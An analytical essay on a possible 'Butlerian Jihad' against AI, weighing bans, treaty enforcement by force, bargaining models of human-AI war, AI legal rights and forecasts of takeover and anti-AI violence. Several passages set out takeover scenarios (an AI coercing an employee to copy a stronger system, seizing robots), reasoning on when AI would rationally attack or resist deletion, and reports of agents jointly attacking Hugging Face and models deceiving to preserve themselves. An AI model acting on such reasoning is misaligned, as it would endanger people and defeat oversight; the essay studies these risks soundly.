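Most writers who invoke the Butlerian Jihad approvingly want to ban advanced AI without a war. In *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* (2021), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed that societies treat advanced AI like human-animal hybrids, as something decent people do not make. He thought that people who argue from safety concede too much, because their arguments imply that we should welcome a superior machine once engineers have made it safe. Michael Cuenco's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.* (2023), in the magazine Compact, also applied Herbert's term to a political ban.

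Hoel identifies a weakness in most current proposals. The October 2025 statement and MIRI's treaty would both allow superintelligence once it was safe, so every apparent advance in safety would reopen the argument, and companies with billions at stake would push for permission. A taboo avoids that weakness and is much closer to Herbert's commandment. But it would also rule out a safe machine that could cure diseases, and many people who fear AI would not accept that. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

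James Poulos, an editor at the conservative outlet Blaze Media, rejects the whole idea in *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*. He points to the nuclear destruction of Earth in the *Dune* prequels. He argues that for five hundred years Westerners have fought wars they saw as so existential that "the ends sacralize any means necessary", and that millions have died as a result. As a Christian, he would rather people freely chose to switch machines off and lived as human beings than defined themselves by a war against technology.

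Poulos's warning about means is the most useful part of the essay for readers who don't share his faith, and it applies just as well to people who would fight to prevent extinction. His alternative, freely switching off the machines, is less convincing as policy because it works only if everyone who owns a dangerous machine does it. He also calls proposals for airstrikes on data centers "jihad-like", though in the best-known one, governments would use them to enforce a treaty, which is very different from a holy war.

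### What made earlier bans hold or leak

Earlier bans suggest that moral feeling helps but is rarely enough. The table compares three of them with a possible ban on advanced AI.

| | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of evasion | A skilled laboratory and many failures | Low for a government | Billions of dollars | Very high now, but falling |
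| Visibility | A child is hard to hide forever | Low | Very high | High for large data centers, low for research |
| Military value | None | Doubtful | Little, for electricity alone | High |
| Moral revulsion | Strong | Strong | Opinion is divided | Opinion is divided |
| Result | No confirmed clone | One huge violation, several smaller ones | Some countries reversed their bans | Unknown |

Scientists have refrained from cloning people without much law to stop them. A 2005 United Nations declaration calling for a ban was not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Cloning was dangerous, and few people had any use for it. Dolly the sheep was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had broken a related taboo by editing the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but the girls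 had already been born. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, punishing its maker afterward would not help.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. The treaty had no inspectors who could have investigated. Many other governments chose not to develop biological weapons, largely because they did not expect much from weapons that are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their users. The United States had given up its own program in 1969, before there was a treaty.

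No country that gave up nuclear power tried to cheat, since running a secret power station would make no sense, but some voters and governments changed their minds. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out their reactors, but later governments abandoned the plan, and Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. Germany completed its phase-out, closing its last three reactors in April 2023. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987 but kept importing nuclear electricity from France. A country that banned advanced AI might similarly end up using foreign AI, and it would still be exposed to any disaster that foreign AI caused.

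Military value is the greatest obstacle to a ban on AI. MIRI's draft treaty cites the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a case in which governments forbade a weapon before armies used it widely, but armies lost very little by giving up those lasers. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because governments want them badly. Almost every country has joined the treaty against their spread, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have built them. Four failures is a good record for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but the same number would mean a ban on superintelligence had failed completely, if MIRI is right about the danger.

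### How enforcement could lead to war

To guard against the risk of a single failure, MIRI's draft agreement would allow the use of force. It first calls for sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. If these failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country that was building superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. These could include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had made the same argument more bluntly in Time in 2023, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

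Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to comply. The precedents in their treaty support this only for weaker countries. They cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, yet Iran answered the 2025 strikes with missiles. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb in 2006. It faced sanctions, but nobody attacked it. The countries most able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, are both nuclear powers.

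Others think the threat of force could restrain those two powers without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country that built superintelligence first could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and destroy them. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing data centers. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe great powers are already in roughly this position, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which response and by building large data centers far from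 cities.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike first, against a project that might never succeed.

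Such a project may also be hard to detect. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warned that spies who count chips and watch power stations could miss a breakthrough in methods. They could also mistake a harmless data center for a dangerous one and cause a needless attack. Fear of sabotage would make detection even harder, because it would give governments a reason to scatter and bury their computers.

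Even with good intelligence, a government would have to decide how much progress is too much. Suppose it believes that a rival's project has a 10 percent chance of ending its independence, and that bombing the project has a 4 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which it considers equally bad. It would attack on those numbers, but not if its analysts lowered the first figure to 2 percent. Nobody can measure either chance that precisely. The rival also has to guess what the government believes, so it cannot know when it is about to provoke a war.

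Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfectly clear limits. That was true in the Cold War, but the two sides came close to disaster more than once while learning each other's limits. MIRI's treaty would reduce this uncertainty by setting a numerical limit and adding inspections. Under either plan, it would still be dangerous to bomb a nuclear power that had decided to go ahead with advanced AI.

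Retaliation could also escalate beyond leaders' control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments program fleets of drones to respond automatically to any border violation. Each response triggers another, and leaders who want to stop are afraid of looking weak. In another scenario, a government uses military force against a robotics company that has attacked a foreign country, and similar companies elsewhere take up arms against their own governments. These scenarios are hypothetical and are not meant as forecasts. No AI company has an army today, and a government that wanted to close an American one could do so with a court order and police.

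The wartime strikes on data centers in Russia, Ukraine and the Gulf in 2026 show that governments already at war will hit these buildings, so part of MAIM's threat is believable. But the strikes were not attempts to stop AI, and they are much weaker evidence about whether a government at peace would start a war to stop a training run.

### State force and private violence

A government that attacked another country's data center might be breaking international law. The UN Charter allows countries to use force in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and Article 51 refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. MIRI argues in its draft that superintelligence could arrive so fast that countries would have to defend themselves before any armed attack. Israel made a similar argument in 1981 after it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor,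 and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Countries that signed MIRI's treaty would have accepted the risk of such strikes, but those that refused could make a strong case that a strike on them was aggression.

State force under a treaty is very different from private violence, even when both have the same aim. A government can try sanctions first, check its evidence with inspectors, and stop when the other side complies. Under MIRI's draft, it would also have to defend its decision before the council. The man accused of firebombing Altman's house had no authority to speak for anyone and no way to offer terms. Killing an executive would not have stopped OpenAI's other employees, let alone its competitors in China. So even someone who accepts MIRI's whole argument about extinction has no reason to think a private attack would help.

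Private violence could make war between states more likely. If the United States and China each expected the other to sabotage its AI projects, and unidentified saboteurs then burned a large data center in one country, that country's government might blame the other country.

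## Whether people and AI systems could go to war

When governments fight over AI, the AI systems are property that one side wants to control or destroy. In the *Dune* prequels, by contrast, an AI system commands one of the armies.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether a war of that second kind could happen. He considers AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can plan around what people are likely to do, and are roughly as powerful as people. They need not be conscious or hate anyone. Goldstein expects companies to build such systems, because an AI that can carry out long plans is worth more to them and nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. But he doesn't think conflicting goals are enough to start a war, because war damages both sides and most rivals settle their disputes without it.

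### Why rivals usually have a deal that beats war

Goldstein bases his reasoning on the bargaining theory of war set out in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose people and AI systems want the same resources, such as computing power, energy and land, with a total value of 1. If they fight, AI wins everything with probability p, and people win it with probability 1 − p. Whichever side wins, AI loses c<sub>A</sub> from the fighting and people lose c<sub>H</sub>. On average, fighting is therefore worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to AI and 1 − p − c<sub>H</sub> to people.

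They could instead agree that AI gets a share x and people get the rest, 1 − x. AI prefers this to war if x is more than p − c<sub>A</sub>. People prefer it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c<sub>H</sub>, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c<sub>H</sub>. Both sides therefore do better than war with any share in this range:

p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>H</sub>

The range is as wide as the harm war would do to the two sides combined, so a deal exists whenever war does any harm. If AI has a 0.3 chance of winning and war would do each side harm equal to 0.1 of what is at stake, the range for AI's share runs from 0.2 to 0.4. A share of 0.3 for AI would leave each side 0.1 better off than fighting.

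The result rests on several assumptions. Each side acts as a single player and gets no pleasure from fighting. Neither likes to gamble, so each would take half the resources for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. Both agree on the odds of winning a war, and they can divide the resources in any proportion.

A Butlerian Jihad would violate the last assumption. Herbert's commandment forbids thinking machines altogether, so a believer would refuse AI any share above zero, while AI in the example would rather fight than accept less than 0.2. Fearon thought that few disputes are really all or nothing, because rivals can offer money or concessions on other matters. Powell (2006) argued that even all-or-nothing disputes are problems of trust, because two sides could draw lots for the prize instead of fighting if each believed that the other would accept losing.

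### How growing power can ruin the deal

Two sides might both gain from a deal today, but the deal is hard to trust if one side is getting stronger, because that side can demand a new one later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Goldstein thinks it would be unusually severe between people and AI.

Extend the example to two periods, with new resources worth 1 in each. AI's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and, if there is no war, rises to 0.95 in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps everything in both. Such a war costs each side 0.1 in each period, because the damage lasts. If people fight immediately, they can expect:

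2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2

If they wait, the most they can get in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period AI could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from a war, so it would accept no less in a deal, and people would get at most 0.15. Their total from waiting is at most:

1 + 0.15 = 1.15

People do better by attacking, even if AI offers them everything it has in the first period. Both sides would prefer to war a deal in which AI promises people all of the first period's resources and 0.25 of the second's, for a total of 1.25. AI would keep 0.75, far more than the 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 it can expect from an immediate war. But in the second period AI could get 0.85 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.75. People can see this in advance, and no court could hold AI to its promise.

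Fearon pointed out that the declining side in such a case fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack.

This version also assumes that both sides foresee the change in power exactly and value the second period as much as the first, that neither gains by striking first, and that people can slow AI's growth only through war. The answer is also sensitive to the numbers. If AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.85, people could get as much as 1.25 by waiting. If people lost 0.15 per period from war instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth only 1.1. In the model, a preventive war is therefore justified only when people expect AI to become overwhelmingly strong and expect to beat it before then with little loss, and it would be hard to be confident of both.

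Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI models have improved predictably as companies trained them with more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems also help build better ones, which could make progress faster and faster. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because rivals may be able to adjust a bargain if power shifts gradually.

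AI systems could follow the same reasoning and attack first. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI risk had focused on an AI that carries out its instructions disastrously and had paid too little attention to one that sees people as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them.

The obvious remedy is to limit how strong AI becomes. Goldstein recommends this, and a treaty on AI training would also do it. In Fearon's model, even the rising side can benefit from giving up some of its new strength, since that may save it from attack. But Goldstein notes that some of the most likely disputes between people and AI would be about power itself. AI systems that let people install a reliable off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let AI systems improve themselves even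 a little. Compromise is hard when each concession makes the next one harder to refuse.

### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides can also go to war because each is too confident. Suppose people put AI's chance of winning at 0.3, as before, and would give it a share of up to 0.4. If AI puts its own chance at 0.6, it will hold out for at least 0.5, and no share satisfies both. In this example, no deal is possible if AI's estimate of its chance is more than 0.2 higher than people's estimate, because 0.2 is the total share the two sides would lose by fighting.

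Rational rivals could in principle compare what they know and agree on each side's odds of winning. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has information the other lacks and a reason to mislead. A side that looks stronger gets a better deal, so its claims of strength are hard to believe, and proving them may mean losing an advantage. For example, an AI that demonstrated how it could disable a computer network would show engineers what to repair.

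Goldstein thinks AI's strength would be especially hard to judge. Nobody can convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Researchers understand little of how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave differently outside the conditions they were tested in. People and AI have never fought a war to learn from, and some weapons that kill people would not damage a computer. People may also be so sure that AI is only a tool that they never consider bargaining with it.

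Poor information doesn't always lead to war. If both sides were equally unsure, they might estimate similar odds of winning, so Goldstein has to add that people and AI may reason very differently from the same evidence. Uncertainty can even help keep the peace, because in Fearon's model a side that dislikes risk will concede more to avoid the gamble of war.

Goldstein fears that neither side could limit a war once it began. Human enemies often observe unnegotiated limits, such as stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas, because each knows that the other can retaliate in kind. AI systems might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centers may be in human cities. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But that would also give AI systems a base outside human control,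 which would worsen the shift in power he warns about.

These arguments show how a war could start between two sides that would both rather avoid one, but not that it would start. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Whether legal rights for AI would keep the peace

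Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, have proposed changing the law so that people and AI systems both have more to lose from war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems are property. A company can delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and usually has a financial reason to do so. Such a system therefore has a reason to resist. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the system down, but everyone shares the danger if it fights back. The table gives the values that Salib and Goldstein assign to each outcome.

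| | People leave AI alone | People attack AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| AI attacks people | People 0, AI 5,000 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. AI companies face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma over slowing down. Threatening to punish AI systems would not change this, because a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing left to lose.

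Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. Suppose people make AI work for them instead of destroying it, and the two sides share the payoff of 5,000 that people would have won by attacking. AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to an attack, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AI alone. A split of 1,500 and 3,500 satisfies both. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would satisfy both. People would also give something up for as long as the right lasted, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that it would last.

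Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner could abolish the courts, but they could enforce millions of small bargains that each make both sides richer. In the paper's example, every trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

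That sum treats a trade in the distant future as equal to one today. If each trade counted for just 0.1 percent less than the one before, all the trades together, however long they continued, would be worth:

3 / 0.001 = 3,000

Attacking would then be the better strategy. A 0.1 percent chance at each trade that the relationship would end has the same effect. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but in their example this holds only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. The discount might well be that small if AI systems and people traded thousands of times a day, but probably not if they made a few large deals a year.

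Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AI became better than people at every task. An AI might still pay people to maintain its servers if it could use its own time for something more valuable. The argument fails if AI runs short of something that people need to live, such as energy, because keeping people alive might then use resources worth more to AI than their work.

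There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these trading partners could copy themselves or multiply their abilities within a few years, as AI systems might.

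AI systems could also use their earnings to buy computing power and become strong enough to do without people. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. They would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and would not grant them a right to privacy or to copy themselves. They argue that rights are worth the risk because, without rights, AI systems strong enough to threaten people would almost certainly attack. This claim is the weakest point in the argument because the near-certainty comes from the numbers in the table. If most such systems would never have attacked even without rights, giving them wealth could create a new danger.

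The proposed legal rights might make AI systems less likely to attack people, but they could also anger some people and give them another reason to attack AI. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI would see it earning money and owning property. Goldstein warns that politicians might blame AI systems for economic troubles and attack them to distract the public. Some historians think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 for a similar reason.

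### Whether AI systems could fight as one side

All these models treat AI as a single player. In practice, rival companies run many different systems, and copies of the same system work for different customers. Some systems would probably help people fight the others. Goldstein replies that AI systems could gradually learn to act together, starting with strikes or pooled money, and that they could wage a guerrilla war without any government. Salib and Goldstein add that millions of copies with identical goals might behave like one decision-maker.

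According to an August 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test worked together that July to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was not a war by Goldstein's definition, which requires a large, violent and sustained conflict, because the agents broke into computers without violence against anyone. The episode supports his claim that AI systems can cooperate without a government, but the agents shared an interest in one test, which is far short of a common cause against humanity.

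One contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, finds it plausible that a powerful, unified AI with no concern for people would try to take control. The contributor thinks the outcome would be hard to predict if AI systems were divided or cared about people to some extent.

A war also requires fighters whose goals last as long as the war does. Many AI systems get their goals from the instructions for a particular task and don't need them afterward. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves when doing so served their goals. These experiments are good evidence that a model can defend a goal during a test, but weaker evidence that it would pursue the same goal for years.

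AI systems also differ from human enemies because they can be copied, retrained and replaced. An AI with hidden copies might lose little in a defeat. If its cost of war in the first example fell from 0.1 to zero, the smallest share it would accept would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. People could capture an AI system and retrain it to fight for them. They would also struggle to make a lasting agreement with an AI, because a company might replace it within months, and the new model might have different goals.

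Finally, a war needs a rough balance of power. People can switch off a weak AI. Goldstein leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than people because his theory doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to a person stepping on an anthill. If AI went from weak to overwhelming within months, a sudden takeover would be more likely than a war. The war in the prequels lasts almost a century, so AI would have to remain beatable throughout, despite being able to improve itself. A long war is more plausible if people also have powerful AI systems on their side.

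### Wars with people on both sides

AI systems would not have to organize an army if enough people joined them. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, an AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more capable system for it. The two systems then seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people accept them as a government, partly because they want to be on the winning side, and go to war with everyone who refuses. Their supporters win and live comfortably until the systems no longer need them.

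AI systems could also decide the outcome of a conflict between people. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario about robotics companies, employees come to trust their employer more than their government to protect them. Those loyal to the government resign, leaving the government's most determined opponents in control of the companies. The companies' robots can mine materials and build more robots, so the companies can fight without the rest of the economy. The companies' leaders still choose to fight, but they need far fewer followers than any earlier rebels did.

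Another scenario is a warning about Salib and Goldstein's proposal, although it gives robots many more rights than they recommend. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs, and eventually vote and hold office. People become a poor minority, and solar panels replace farms because machines need electricity rather than food. Some people rebel, but the machines easily defeat them, and most of the others starve. Nobody sets out to exterminate humanity, and by the time people turn to violence, they are too weak for it to become a war.

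Critch and Tsimerman wrote all their scenarios to end with the death of nearly everyone, so the endings are not evidence of how such conflicts would usually turn out. The divisions among people in the scenarios are more believable and resemble those Jedlička and Birch expect. Rebels against an AI government might have to fight other people before they reached the machines.

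## How likely each outcome is, compared with sudden takeover

A sudden takeover by AI would leave people no time to organize a Butlerian Jihad, so the likelihood of each outcome depends partly on the other. Forecasters have estimated the danger from AI many times, but predictions of violence against AI tend to be vaguer. For example, RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) calls AI "very likely" to feed extremist ideologies, which is hard to compare with a percentage. Estimates of the violence therefore have to start from past cases and some acknowledged guesswork.

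### Published estimates of the danger from AI

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. They gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimates, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

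| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine the rows into one figure, we would need the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives 23 percent for rapid progress, but that is a forecast of the share of the panel that will eventually choose that scenario, not the probability that it will happen. We can say only that the experts' overall estimate for 2050 is probably between 1 and 5 percent.

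Panelists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent across 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4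 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Differently worded questions produced inconsistent answers. Other respondents in the same survey estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10 percent, twice as high, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the questions promotes the idea of an apocalypse. The difference between the two medians suggests that framing does matter, but it doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

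The answer depends even more on who is asked. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to their audience beforehand, the mean was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. The tournament had separate questions on extinction, as Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The middle 90 percent of answers about extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after analysts removed the seven people who had answered zero.

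The Forecasting Research Institute later brought 22 people from the two camps together to find out why they disagreed. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned participants gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12 percent. The project counted only extinction or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people, or with a tiny economy, for a million years. A takeover that left an AI ruling billions of people and a working economy would not have counted.

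Public figures' estimates are even harder to compare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for extinction, for other catastrophes and for permanent disempowerment.

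None of these figures is an estimate of sudden takeover, but LEAP's 1 to 5 percent by 2050 gives a starting point for a rough one. Suppose half of the catastrophes in that estimate would be takeovers, the rest being accidents or human misuse, and half of all takeovers would kill too few people to be counted. These two adjustments cancel out, so the chance of any takeover is also 1 to 5 percent. If half of takeovers would be sudden, the chance of a sudden takeover by 2050 is 0.5 to 2.5 percent. All three fractions are guesses, and someone who shares the view of the concerned participants would start from a much higher number.

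### What evaluators found in 2026

Evidence about current models is firmer than forecasts for 2050, but less complete than it looks. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the low rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment staff know about would probably do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It adds that if one of these claims is wrong, monitoring and other safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that models may recognize tests more often than its staff believe, and that the models' behavior could change suddenly as they grow.

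In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR that October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had aligned them well or could stop them. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

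The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because capability changes fastest. METR also agrees, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If they had, the rapid scenario deserves more weight than the slow one, and the upper end of the range for sudden takeover is more believable than the lower.

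### Scattered attacks and sustained campaigns

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is:

1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>

At three attacks a year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95 percent. The actual rate depends on which incidents count. There were five attacks on AI figures, institutes and data center sites in the 23 months to November 2026, or about 2.6 a year, which gives 93 percent. Counting only the two that came with a written message gives 65 percent. The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, and the three in April 2026 may not have been. If those were one episode, the rate falls to about 1.6 a year and the chance to 79 percent.

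Five incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical test, they are compatible with any true rate from 0.8 to 6.1 attacks a year, which puts the chance of at least one attack in a given year between 57 and almost 100 percent. This uncertainty hardly matters over several years, because even the lowest of these rates gives a 99 percent chance of another attack by the end of 2031.

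How soon someone might die is less certain. Past campaigns ranged from Kaczynski's, with about one death for every five attacks, to that of the ELF and ALF, with none in 239. At three anti-AI attacks a year, the chance of at least one fatal attack within five years would be 78 percent if one attack in ten killed someone, and 26 percent if one in fifty did. The attackers of April 2026 targeted people's homes, which makes one in ten more plausible than the record of most earlier campaigns would suggest.

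The best guide to the chance of a sustained campaign against AI is the six campaigns against technologies since 1970. Four of the six (67 percent) were sustained, but that rate is probably too high because historians may have forgotten technologies that provoked only a few attacks. If they have forgotten four, the rate is 40 percent. A chance of around 50 percent by 2050 is therefore reasonable, with a range of perhaps 30 to 70 percent. The upper part of that range assumes that established saboteurs, such as the German Vulkangruppe, make AI their main target.

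### Why Laplace's rule is little help with a revolt

Nobody has yet seen a mass revolt against AI, so there is no rate to extrapolate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases like this. Suppose an event has failed to happen in n trials, each with the same unknown chance p, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance that it happens in the next trial is then the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it explains the n failures:

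∫ p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> dp / ∫ (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> dp = 1/(n + 2)

The integrals run from 0 to 1. With no trials at all, the rule gives one half, and after six failures it gives one eighth. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in m further trials is m/(n + m + 1). The rule is difficult to apply because it is hard to decide what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | n without a mass revolt | Chance of a revolt over AI by 2050 |
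|---|---|---|
| A year with known attacks on AI companies or sites, 2025 and 2026 | 2 | 89% |
| A year since 1970 | 57 | 29% |
| A technology that provoked violence since 1970 | 6 | 12.5% |
| The same six plus five that met mainly peaceful opposition | 11 | 8% |

The first two rows treat each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 as a new trial, and the last two treat AI as a single trial. All four are correct uses of the formula. When n is small, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption that a 90 percent chance is as believable as a 1 percent chance, which few people would accept for a revolt. Someone who started by treating the event as very unlikely, with a weight of one-tenth of a success and nine-tenths of a failure, would get 0.1/(n + 1), or 1.4 percent after six failures instead of 12.5 percent.

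The starting assumption would matter much less with hundreds of trials, but getting that many would require including minor technologies, such as fluoridated water, that have little in common with AI.

### From a revolt to a Butlerian Jihad

It is more useful to break the outcome into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. The numbers here are illustrative.

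| Step by 2050 | Chance, given the steps above | Every chance doubled |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a shock that harms millions, such as sudden mass unemployment | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Welfare, courts and elections fail to absorb the anger | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A mass revolt follows | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| It lasts for years, aims at a ban, wins, and the ban endures | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All four | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives a 1.5 percent chance of a mass revolt, or 12 percent if each is doubled. The third step's probability is only 0.1, mainly because the economic crisis in Greece after 2009 did not lead to a mass revolt. The second step's probability may need to be higher if AI progress is rapid, because people would have fewer lawful ways to object if their countries became authoritarian. Assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave about a 25 percent chance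 that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

Nobody can estimate such steps to within a factor of two. Doubling four factors multiplies the result by 16, and halving them divides it by 16, so the estimate for a full Jihad should be a range, from about 0.02 percent (one in 5,000) to 5 percent (one in 20).

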